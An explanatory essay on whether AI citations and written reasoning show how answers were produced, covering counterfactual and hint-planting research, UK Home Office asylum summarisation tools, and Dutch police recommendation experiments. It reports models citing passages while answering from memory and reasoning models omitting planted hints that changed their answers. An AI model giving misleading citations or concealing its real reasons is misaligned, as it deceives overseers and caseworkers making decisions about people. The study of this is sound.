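A citation that doesn't show how the answer was produced can hide a problem even when the cited document is right. Suppose a model learned in training that people with more than £16,000 in savings cannot claim a certain benefit. The agency's guidance gives the same limit, so the citation looks fine. Then the limit rises to £18,000 and the agency updates its guidance. A model that was reading the guidance will give the new limit, while one that was relying on what it learned in training may give the old limit and link to the new page. Nobody could have told the two apart before the change. The risk is greatest for law, official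 guidance and facts about other countries, because training data cover these. A model can't have memorised an applicant's hospital letter, though it can still misread the letter or guess.

Researchers can separate reading from reciting by changing the document and asking again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this on a large scale. Their procedure would work like this for a question about British law:

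1. Ask the model in which year the Human Rights Act came into force, and supply five passages, one of which gives the year as 2000. The model answers "2000" and cites that passage.
2. Change 2000 to 2003 wherever it appears in the passages, including their titles, and leave everything else alone.
3. Ask the same question again, with randomness switched off so that only the edit can change the answer.
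4. Compare the answers. "2003" means the model followed the passage. "2000" means it fell back on its training. If the second answer contains both years or neither, the test gives no verdict.

The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and one version of Meta's Llama. The share of answers that came from training rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 percent for the largest, and was 15.7 percent for Llama. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of these answers still carried a citation, about the same as for answers taken from the passages, so readers could not tell from the presence of a citation where an answer came from.

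The rates depend on the edit. For a mid-sized Qwen model, the rate was 4.6 percent when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. Models seem to fall back on their training when a document looks absurd, which is often sensible. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the altered date, then added the true one and objected that the source looked wrong. The test did not score these cases, although an agency would probably welcome the behaviour.

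If the model repeats "2000" after the edit, it could have answered without the passage, but it may still have used the passage the first time. The test also works only on a short fact that someone can swap, usually a date, and not on a sentence such as "the applicant's account is inconsistent".

Researchers can also test a document's influence by removing it, which doesn't require a false fact. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) remove one document at a time, regenerate the answer, and score how much the wording and citations change. With ten documents this takes eleven runs per question, so they switched it off for their full set of 7,405 questions. In one worked example, a cited document had little influence and seven uncited ones had more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the cut-off for "influential" adjusts to each question so that about half the documents pass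 it.

Removing a document can also fail to show its influence when another document contains the same information. Suppose the hospital letter on page 62 and a family doctor's note on page 88 both say that treatment began in March 2024. Without page 62, the model can take the date from page 88, so the answer stays the same and page 62 looks irrelevant. Page 62 also looks irrelevant if removing it makes the model less sure of its answer without changing that answer. Faizan and Alharthi therefore warn that an unchanged answer does not prove a document had no effect.

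A third approach leaves the supporting document unchanged and tests whether altering another document can shift the citation to it. Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into another document and asked again. The model, Command R+, then cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when it was random and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model and also checked how often it would have cited the document anyway. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the citation moved to the cartoon.

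Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model told to answer from the passages could fairly cite it. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation applies. The rate was 2.9 percent on web text, far lower than on Wikipedia questions. Still, the test establishes that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage even when a better source is available. Three models that other researchers had trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from, presumably because the training did not reward honest citation.

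*How Do LLMs Cite?* examined the inside of a language model and traced the decision to cite to many small components. These components first register a match between the document and the question, and determine the citation only late, at the point where the answer appears.

Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods for flagging unfaithful citations without rerunning every question. They scored each method by how often it ranked an answer from the model's training as more suspicious than an answer from the passages, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Standard software for checking whether citations support an answer did no better than chance. The best method, which compares how likely the model is to produce the disputed word with and without the passages, scored about 0.79.

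That accuracy is still too low to act on when most citations are fine. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers come from the model's training rather than the cited source, and a detector catches 70 percent of them while wrongly flagging 25 percent of the rest. It would flag 56 answers correctly and 230 wrongly. About four out of five warnings would be false, and staff would soon ignore them.

### Planting a hint and searching the reasoning for it

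Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers use planted hints to test whether this text shows how the model reached its answer. It is easy to assume it does, because the text comes first and often includes false starts and corrections.

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else has changed. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If it presents only a case for C on the merits and never mentions the professor, it has left out the likely cause of the switch.

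Such hints are common in office work. A caseworker might type "my manager thinks this one is a refusal, please summarise the evidence". If that remark changes the recommendation, an explanation that cites only gaps in the medical records would hide its influence.

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic. It tested six kinds of hint on the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer.

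| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the hint (average over all kinds) | 25% | 39% |
| Reasoning mentioned a hint described as coming from unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |
| Relative fall in mentions on a harder set of questions | 44% | 32% |

Both models usually did not mention the hint, and they left it out more often on harder questions, where a reader would most want an honest account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out (2,064 tokens, or word fragments, against 1,439). This does not fit well with an objection Sun reports from later work, that a model may fail to mention a hint only because a limited computing budget leaves its reasoning incomplete.

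A better objection is that these hints were too easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is C" without any reasoning, so it has nothing to write down. Researchers at the evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning is much more informative when the model has to work through a clue to use it. This is more reassuring for someone watching for an elaborate plan than for an agency worried about bias, because an applicant's nationality or a manager's remark can sway an answer without any reasoning.

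The percentages are for two models from early 2025 and may not hold for others. *Lie to Me* (2026), which examines open-weight reasoning models, cites earlier evidence that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one comparison it describes, reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but the comparison used only one kind of hint. It also describes other work that found unfaithful reasoning without any planted hints.

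*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another gap in open-weight models, between the reasoning text and the answer that follows it. Many products show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so an official could miss the influence of a hint even when the full reasoning mentions it.

### How far to trust a faithfulness score

A supplier might respond by quoting a faithfulness score. Sun's 2026 thesis, which is largely about such scores, explains that they are hard to validate because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. Every score comes from an indirect test that rests on its own assumptions.

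Researchers test words highlighted as the basis for an answer by deleting them and checking whether the model becomes less confident, or by keeping only those words and checking whether the answer stays the same. Both edits produce broken text unlike the model's usual input, so any change may be due to the broken text itself. Researchers test written reasons by inserting a word that changes the answer and checking whether the reason mentions it. Critics reply that this shows only whether the answer and the reason are consistent, which they could be without sharing a cause.

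Two main kinds of test check whether a chain of reasoning shows how the model produced its answer. One edits the input or the reasoning text and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The other alters the model itself so that it unlearns the knowledge stated in a reasoning step, then checks the answer. The unlearning tests are flawed because unlearning irrelevant or scrambled text can also shift the scores substantially.

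Sun and co-authors tested whether training a model to do better on one of these measures also improved its results on the others, using three medium-sized models, two sets of questions and six measures. Gains on one text-editing test usually did not carry over to the others of that type. Training on the unlearning measure brought more consistent gains across both families of tests. The researchers concluded that the measures capture different properties and that a single score can mislead. A buyer who hears that a system's explanations are "90 percent faithful" should ask which test produced the number and whether the supplier trained the model on that test.

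Sun also examined whether highlighting can show which part of the supplied text a model used, a question closer to casework. The researchers built test cases in which the answer revealed which part the model had used. For example, a model receives two documents, one that would lead to the answer "Philadelphia" and one that would lead to "Cleveland". If it answers "Cleveland", it must have used the second document, and a good highlighter should mark the word "Cleveland" in that document.

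Across five models and four sets of questions, widely used highlighting methods often marked the wrong place. Methods based on gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each input word would shift the output, did poorly. The researchers' own new method, which reads signals from particular components inside the model, did best in most cases. The position of the information and the length of the text affected all the methods, which is a concern for a 140-page file. Good scores on the usual faithfulness tests did not guarantee good results here.

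When an interface highlights a paragraph and labels it "used for this answer", the label is an estimate, and often a poor one. A more accurate label would be "This paragraph may help you check the answer".

### Using a reason that may not be the real one

That second label suggests the main reply to all these findings, which is that a caseworker who can settle the question by opening page 62 doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. People routinely treat each other's sources this way. If a colleague reached a view on instinct and found the supporting paragraph later, the paragraph still supports the view equally well.

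Checking a system's stated reasons is enough only when it also checks the answer. Suppose a system recommends refusing asylum because the applicant gave two different dates for an arrest. The caseworker can confirm from the file that the dates differ, but must judge whether the difference shows dishonesty or only the ordinary effects of time and distress on memory. If the system in fact gave weight to the applicant's nationality, every stated reason could be checked and found accurate, and the recommendation would still be improper.

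Forecasts have a similar problem. A risk tool may rate someone as likely to reoffend, citing three earlier convictions and no fixed address. An officer can verify both facts in minutes, but they do not show that the person will reoffend. The outcome comes months or years after the decision and may never be recorded. If the officer detains the person, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. The officer can therefore judge the conclusion only by how convincing the explanation sounds, which is a poor guide. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 200 people in which persuasive explanations of wrong answers kept users' trust about as high as ordinary explanations did.

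Missing evidence is harder to notice because everything on the screen may be correct. If a summary leaves out the one report that contradicts it, checking every link it gives will make the caseworker more confident. To find the omission, the caseworker has to search the file for evidence against the recommendation or read the whole file, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

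## Asylum casework in the United Kingdom: one AI tool with references and one without

An omission of that kind matters in an asylum claim because one answer in a long interview may decide whether someone gets protection. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, now gives asylum caseworkers two AI tools that shorten their reading. One summarises interviews and the other searches guidance on conditions abroad. When the ministry tried them out in 2024, only the search tool gave references to its sources.

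A claim begins with a registration interview, followed by a longer one in which the applicant explains what they fear and why. A caseworker, who may not have held the interview, then decides the claim in writing. Most people who are refused can appeal to a tribunal. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by barristers that the digital rights group Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026, explains the two-stage legal test. The caseworker first asks whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would make them fear persecution, and whether they do fear it. If so, the caseworker asks whether persecution is reasonably likely on return, which is a lower standard of proof.

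Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to write a short summary of the applicant's interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, so that caseworkers can quickly refamiliarise themselves with the case. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool for questions about the applicant's country. It finds and summarises relevant material from the Home Office's country policy notes and past responses to country information requests. Caseworkers use it to prepare for the interview and to write the decision.

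The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains why only one of the tools gave references. The designers of the summary tool left them out to reduce technical complexity during the pilot. The designers of the search tool included references and required caseworkers to open the full country document.

### The 2024 pilots

Each pilot compared caseworkers who had the tool with colleagues in the same two units who did not. The summary pilot ran in two eight-week phases.

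| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| References to the source | No | Yes |
| When | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
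| Change in decision quality | None detected | None detected |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 percent of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. With the search tool, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They logged these times themselves.

The Home Office also surveyed the caseworkers who had used the tools. It published only percentages, but they convert neatly into people.

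| Survey answer | Percentage | People |
|---|---|---|
| Summary helped me understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 of 26 |
| Would keep using the summaries | 65% | 17 of 26 |
| Summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 of 26 |
| Not fully confident in the summary | 23% | 6 of 26 |
| Confident that the search tool was accurate | 79% | 31 of 39 |
| Would keep using the search tool | 54% | 21 of 39 |
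| Not confident that the search tool was accurate | 5% | 2 of 39 |

The 23 percent that ministers and critics have both quoted since then is six of the 26 people who replied, out of 60 in the first phase. Even if those 26 were a random sample of caseworkers, the true share could be from about 11 to 42 percent, and they were not random, since the other 34 didn't reply. Only six people replied after the second phase, and the Home Office left their answers out.

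Users also judged that the search tool gave enough information and references for 82 percent of queries. The Home Office does not say how many queries that covers.

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. The number of summaries is also missing, but the 334 logged cases suggest that the specialists removed about 30.

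### Whether the references made a difference

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 11 users of the summary tool. Some said they had saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its information came from. This is plausible, since a caseworker who wants to confirm one sentence has to search 50 pages for it. But "some" of 11 people is a handful at most, and they were reporting an impression.

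Comparing the two tools provides little evidence about the effect of references. If six of 26 people were less than fully confident in the summaries, the other 20 (77 percent) were fully confident, almost the same as the 79 percent who were confident in the search tool. A larger share of people wanted to keep the summary tool, which gave no references, than the search tool, which did. The search tool saved more time per case, but the tasks differed. Searching country documents for a relevant passage can take a long time whether or not the answer includes references, whereas a caseworker with a transcript already has the right document open. The Home Office also ran the pilots in different units, which it chose because they were available. To find out what references do, it would have had to give some caseworkers summaries with page numbers and others the same summaries without them. Earlier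 experiments on the general public suggest that sources help people reject wrong answers, but the asylum pilots neither confirm nor contradict that.

A more basic problem is that the specialists' screening removed most of the errors that could have shown whether caseworkers rely on the tool too much. The screening was right, because these were real claims. But if almost every summary is correct, a caseworker who checks nothing will do about as well as one who checks every line. The survey answers about confidence also concern summaries that an expert had already approved.

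The Home Office checked for overreliance by asking interviewees about it, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. These self-reports are weak evidence, because people may not notice when they defer to a system, and any interviewee who did notice would have had to admit to something their employer forbids.

### "No detected change in decision quality"

To measure decision quality, the Home Office scored a dip-sample (a small selection of finished cases) with Calibre, its usual quality assurance system. A similar share of decisions passed with and without each tool, and no reviewer blamed the summary tool for a failure. The Home Office does not give the sample size or the scores.

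Any plausible sample would have been too small to reveal a moderate change in decision quality, because ordinary decisions fail so often that the results are noisy. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration, gives Calibre scores for the main adult units in the year from April 2024, which covers both pilots. Assessors rated only 51 percent of sampled decisions satisfactory and judged 7 percent to be probably wrong in outcome or to contain a serious failure on a matter such as safeguarding. With a pass rate near one half, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 percentage points either way between the two groups in the summary pilot, even if the Home Office scored all 429 logged cases. For the search tool the figure is about 9 points. Both figures would be larger if the Home Office scored only a dip-sample.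 The pilots therefore probably rule out a disastrous fall in quality, but they could easily have missed a tool that spoiled one decision in twenty.

Calibre's reliability is doubtful. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54 percent of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62 percent, and nobody could reconcile the two. When senior caseworkers checked the specialists who do the scoring, only 38 percent of the checks on decisions were satisfactory.

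The barristers object that Calibre was the wrong measure. They seem to have misunderstood it as comparing only how many decisions reached the same outcome, when it grades errors in how a caseworker handled the claim. Their stronger point is that the Home Office should have measured how often the tools picked up or missed the facts that mattered to each claim. The specialists' 9 percent figure is a partial measure of this, but the Home Office has not explained what counted as an inaccuracy or how many of the faults were omissions.

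### Rollout to all caseworkers

The Home Office called its findings small-scale and recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout. It extended the search tool to all asylum units by July 2025. Tuckett found that the tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". In a survey of 252 caseworkers that summer, 95 had used the search tool and 142 had not used any AI tool. Seventy-two agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. These answers were less favourable than those in the pilot, but the question was not specific to the search tool, and at least 28 of the people who answered it had never used an AI tool. Some staff had also used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, which the Home Office does not allow.

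The summaries went live on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, in a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris had given the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 percent in response to a question about error rates (*Asylum*, Norris 2026). Asked also how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers, he replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence, that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document, and that the department was setting up the same kind of evaluation and feedback as for the search tool, which has an inbox for reporting errors. He did not mention specialists checking every summary first, as they had in the pilot.

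In the pilot, specialists removed faulty summaries before anyone used them, but this does not appear to be happening now. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, found that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate in these checks was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of the 203 live summaries the Home Office checked had failed. That is 22 percent, well above the pilot's 9 percent even allowing for chance. The comparison is uncertain because the Home Office has not published its marking form, and a "fail" in 2026 may be stricter than "inaccurate or missing information" in 2024. If the live rate is typical, about one summary in five has a fault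 that the Home Office itself would mark as a fail, and in nearly every case the caseworker is the first person to read it.

The Home Office has not said publicly whether the live summaries now cite the transcript. In 2025 it said only that it could revisit the matter. The day after the launch, Norris said the live tool produced "a concise summary document" and did not mention references. The barristers say that the summaries do not point to their sources, but they rely on the evaluation of the 2024 version. The most recent hint is a Home Office spokesperson's remark to WIRED, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), that caseworkers use the tools only "to assist in navigating interview records and policy information". Page references would help caseworkers navigate a record, but the spokesperson might have used the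 same words for summaries without them.

The Home Office refused a freedom of information request about the evaluation of the pilots. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, upheld the refusal. The published summary, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), says that the information related to the making of government policy and that someone had supplied information in confidence. The ruling has no bearing on whether the tools are accurate or lawful.

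Citing cyber security, the Home Office also refuses to publish the prompt, the standing instruction that tells the model how to summarise an interview. The prompt would show what the Home Office had asked the model to keep, though not why the model left out a particular answer.

### Whether caseworkers read the whole transcript

Ministers' main defence is that a summary cannot decide a claim, because caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. The barristers reply that this undermines the case for the tool, since they find it hard to see how it saves time if caseworkers must read the full transcript carefully to check the summary. They suspect that in practice caseworkers rely on the summary and read less.

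That inference is a little hasty. People read a long document faster when they already know roughly what it contains, and users in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. A 49-minute review is also long enough to read a 50-page transcript at about a page a minute, but it is equally consistent with skimming. Average times cannot show which happened, which is why the barristers want an audit trail showing that caseworkers have viewed the source material. The Home Office logs caseworkers' questions to the search tool, but these logs do not show whether anyone read the country document afterwards.

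*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a campaigner at Open Rights Group and a co-author at SOAS University of London, complains that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original. This and the minister's statement can both be true, because someone can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. Having read the summary first may also affect what they notice.

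Working conditions make thorough reading less likely. In Tuckett's survey, 211 of 252 caseworkers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and only five said quality. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. Requiring caseworkers to read everything is a weak safeguard if the time it takes counts against them.

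Page references would not reveal what a summary leaves out. The barristers suggest an index instead, with entries such as "Paragraphs 10, 34 and 56" for the passages about torture. An index can miss a passage too, but it directs caseworkers to the applicant's own words rather than giving them a finished account to rely on. It would probably save less time than a summary, and the Home Office has published nothing to show that it considered an index.

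### What the legal opinion concludes

The barristers do not argue that using AI in asylum cases is unlawful in itself. They accept it if there are proper safeguards and a person really makes the decision. Most of their conclusions describe risks. A caseworker who relies on a summary that omits an important fact has failed to consider relevant evidence, which can make the decision unlawful. A public body also has a duty to make reasonable enquiries before it acts, so the Home Office should find out how accurate the tools are and whether they affect some groups of applicants more than others. (In the summary pilot it found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and said that the numbers were too small to test every other characteristic.)

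In one of their criticisms, the barristers assume that the search tool, like the summaries, gives no references. This is mistaken, or at least inconsistent with the evaluation, in which pilot users were asked about the tool's references and mostly found them sufficient.

Open Rights Group has also described the opinion as stronger than it is. In October 2026 the group said the opinion had concluded that failing to follow the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for its own departments, and other rules was likely to be unlawful. The barristers do think the Home Office is falling short of the Playbook and that a court would find the Playbook relevant, but they wrote that a direct legal duty to follow all of it was unlikely at present. Their firmest conclusion is about secrecy. They think fairness gives applicants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and to see the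 output, and that keeping them uninformed is likely to be unlawful.

### Explaining to the caseworker and explaining to the applicant

In April 2026, Norris confirmed to Parliament that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and said that AI had not changed this. In an earlier reply quoted by the barristers, the department reasoned that the summary is only an additional aid and that the caseworker must still review the full transcript.

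Even a summary with perfect references would explain things only to the caseworker. Suppose an applicant says on page 12 of her interview that soldiers came to her house, and on page 31 that they returned a month later and took her brother. The summary reports only the first visit. A link to page 12 helps the caseworker confirm that visit, but nothing on the screen points to page 31. The caseworker then writes in the refusal letter that the soldiers showed no continuing interest in her family.

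The applicant can contest that reason, but only after a refusal. She is entitled to the transcript and the recording, so her lawyer can show the tribunal page 31, regardless of whether a person or a language model overlooked it. She can't argue that a tool caused the mistake and may be repeating it in other people's cases, because she doesn't know that one was used.

If the Home Office had shown the applicant the summary before the decision, she would probably have noticed the gap at once, because she already knew what she had said. An official has to read the whole transcript to find an omission. But many applicants would need a translation and time to respond, and handling their corrections might use up much of the 23 minutes saved. The Home Office can also fairly say that a caseworker's private notes would not normally go to the applicant either, though that comparison is weaker when the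 department's own checks find faults in a fifth of the notes.

With the search tool, there is a smaller gap between what the caseworker and the applicant's lawyer can see. The Home Office publishes its country policy notes, so if a refusal letter cites one, the lawyer can read the same passage as the caseworker and dispute it. But the lawyer can't see the question the caseworker typed. A caseworker who asks whether an applicant could live safely in the capital may get different evidence from one who asks what dangers the applicant would face there.

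Applicants will not catch every mistake, however much they see, because nobody appeals against a grant of asylum that they should not have received. According to Tuckett, a Home Office team sampled 47 grants in August and September 2025 and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision. Tuckett does not connect these failures with AI. Only caseworkers and their reviewers can catch errors in the applicant's favour, and references to the transcript would help them do so.

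## Police recommendations and parole decisions

The asylum pilots could not measure whether a tool had swayed anyone's decision. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a survey experiment with Dutch police officers that came closer to measuring this, because the researchers controlled what the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. In May 2021, they sent the survey to about 400 officers through four local departments. The final sample was 124 officers, who answered 294 scenarios in total.

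In each scenario, the officers had to help seal off the area around a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. The scenario described how the suspects had fled and showed a map with two locations. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations, and the officer chose where to go.

The researchers randomly varied two features of the recommendation, which made four groups. The recommended location either matched or contradicted what officers would expect, as established in earlier interviews. The recommendation came either alone or with a one-sentence reason.

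| Scenario | Reason for the expected location | Reason for the other location |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary, suspects on a scooter with a German number plate | It is on the quickest route to Germany | Burglars often flee along quiet roads |
| Cash machine robbery, suspects in a fast car | Robbers often flee by the highway | It stops the suspects escaping into the next town |
| Stabbing, suspect driving east | It is a central point on a major road leading east | It is a central point where many escape routes meet |

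An officer could use the map to check part of a reason, such as whether the location was near the highway. Nothing on the screen showed whether the suspects would go that way, and no reason came with a source. The researchers had also written a plausible reason for each location, so a reason was not evidence that a recommendation was better.

### Officers trusted the system more when it agreed with them

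The officers rated their trust in each recommendation on five statements, for example that the AI had used the correct information. The table gives the average on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation went against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation matched officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

A match raised trust by 0.38 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.62. A reason raised it by 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.40, which is compatible with no effect. The officers noticed the reasons, since they rated recommendations with reasons as more detailed.

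Because officers' trust depended on whether the system matched their own judgement, Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that supports what one already thinks) and not to automation bias, which would lead them to adopt the system's errors. Officers who listen only when the system agrees with them keep their own errors, so a system designed to correct a prejudice about a neighbourhood would fail with the officers who held it.

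The article's summary overstates the evidence when it says that officers "trust and follow" recommendations that match their judgement. Officers' trust in recommendations that contradicted their judgement was still above the midpoint of the scale, and the article does not report how often they followed each kind. Officers with more trust were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation. In the article's regression, the difference in trust between matching and contrary recommendations corresponds to following them about 59 percent of the time instead of 57.

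The experiment included a group that received no recommendation, whose choices would have shown where officers went unaided. The researchers left this group out of the published analysis because it could not be used to test their preregistered hypotheses, so the published results do not show how much automation bias there was.

Calling the pattern a bias may also be unfair to the officers. An officer who knows that cash machine robbers usually take the highway has a good reason to doubt a system that suggests otherwise. The scenarios had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether doubting the system was a mistake.

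Among officers who got no reasons, those given a matching recommendation scored 5.60 for general trust in technology, and those given a contrary one scored 5.03. Their trust in the recommendation differed by 0.53 points. Among officers who got reasons, general trust in technology was nearly equal, and trust in the recommendation differed by only 0.27 points. The researchers suggest that the recommendations themselves may have changed how officers felt about technology. That is possible, but if the groups differed by chance from the start, the true effect of agreement may be smaller than 0.38.

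### What 294 answers can rule out

The interval for the effect of giving reasons suggests that a rise in trust of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely. A rise of 0.3 is still possible, and would be nearly as large as the effect of agreeing with the officer. Selten and colleagues write that prior knowledge matters far more than explanation, but their two estimates differ by only 0.24 points, and chance could easily produce a difference that large in a sample like this.

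The null result also applies only to trust. The article did not compare how often officers followed recommendations with and without reasons. That comparison would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so it could have missed an effect as large as the largest effect of explanations in Kim's experiment, which was 11 points.

Most of the reasons repeated something officers already knew or could see on the map. A reason that added new evidence, such as a traffic camera's sighting of the car, might have worked differently.

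### Citizens who asked whether to report a fraud

Members of the public reacted more strongly in two experiments by an overlapping team. The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses reports of trade fraud, such as a web shop that never delivers, and advises people whether to file a report. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock version on representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. Every participant received the same recommendation, followed by a randomly chosen explanation, and then decided whether to file, according to an earlier summary of the work, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021).

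The first experiment compared three kinds of explanation: how the system reaches its advice, why it gave this advice in this case, and a combination of the two. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The 2021 summary reports little variation between them, but Nieuwenhuizen, quoted in Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, said that explaining the specific decision had a substantial effect and describing the procedure only a small one. The second experiment added instructions on what the person could do to get the outcome they wanted. These had a "limited but real effect on trust", according to the 2021 summary.

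The police then asked Nieuwenhuizen to rewrite the live tool's messages that advise against filing a report. Buyers can easily check some of the new reasons, such as that they have not waited long enough, which they can compare with the date of the order. They have to take the police's word for it when the message says that the police system lists the shop as trustworthy. A general description of the procedure gives them nothing to check against their own purchase.

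Utrecht University also reports that before the rewriting, 72 percent of real users whom the tool advised not to report filed a report anyway, and that 9.4 percent of participants did so in the experiment when given a specific reason. These figures are not directly comparable, because the real users believed that someone had cheated them out of money, while the participants were trying out a mock tool in a survey. The effect of the reason is the difference between 9.4 percent and the rate among participants who saw no explanation, which the university does not give.

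Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an explanation would work just as well for bad advice as for good. The experiments could not test this because the recommendation never varied. They measured whether people complied, but if a buyer who really has been defrauded complies with advice not to file a report, the police never hear of the crime.

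### Why citizens and officers might differ

Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the difference between officers and citizens. Officers know from training and experience where suspects run, so a one-line reason adds little. Few citizens know what the police count as reportable fraud, so they can learn something new from a reason.

A prior opinion may matter separately from expertise. The officers' scenarios were designed to provoke such an opinion. Survey participants had little reason to feel strongly about an invented purchase, but a real buyer who has lost €200 usually has a strong view without being an expert. This could explain why 72 percent ignored the live tool's advice, although the older messages may simply have been poor.

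Officers are also accountable for their decisions, and "the system recommended it" is a weak defence if the suspects escape because a patrol waited in the wrong place. But the officers in the survey were not deploying real patrols, so accountability can explain the difference only if they answered the questionnaire as they would have acted at work.

The two groups may also want different things from an explanation. Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, described in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, concludes that the same information cannot serve every audience. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (2024) found that usefulness and ease of use mattered more to Dutch police employees who use text-classification software than being able to understand the model.

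Some of the contrast may come from differences in study design. The citizen samples were six and eight times as large as the officer sample, so smaller effects could be detected in them. The tasks also differed, with one group predicting an escape route and the other deciding whether to file a report.

### Retired officers and lay users on the same task

In a later study, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, gave the same task to 12 officers who had retired from the Dutch police within the previous five years and 180 lay users recruited from Prolific. In each of eight rounds, participants chose which of several crime hotspots should get a patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision within three minutes.

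The assistant gave either no explanation or one presented as text, a chart, or both. The explanations were mostly feature-based. They gave a confidence score and the percentage contributed by each factor, such as past crime, geography or weather, and mentioned a similar earlier case. Participants could not check the percentages, but they could compare the assistant's choice with investigation notes, which described past offenders' habits and intelligence from colleagues and pointed to a hotspot. Everyone had these notes, including the participants who saw no explanation.

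The retired officers' trust, on a scale from −100 to +100, averaged 61 with text and chart together and 41 with the other displays. The 12 officers were spread over four displays, so the higher average comes from about three people. Lay users' trust did not differ detectably between displays, although they rated the chart, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation.

Decisions did not improve in either group. The retired officers picked the correct hotspot in about four rounds out of eight and the lay users in about three. The researchers had designed the rounds so that the assistant was right in four and the notes in five. Anyone who always followed the notes would therefore have beaten both groups' averages.

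The same plan makes the null result on decisions less surprising. The researchers labelled the assistant's trustworthiness as high in four rounds and low in four, based on its data for the location. The assistant was right in two of the four rounds in each group, so even a participant who judged the quality of its data perfectly would have learned nothing about when to follow it. The study is therefore a weak test of whether explanations can improve decisions.

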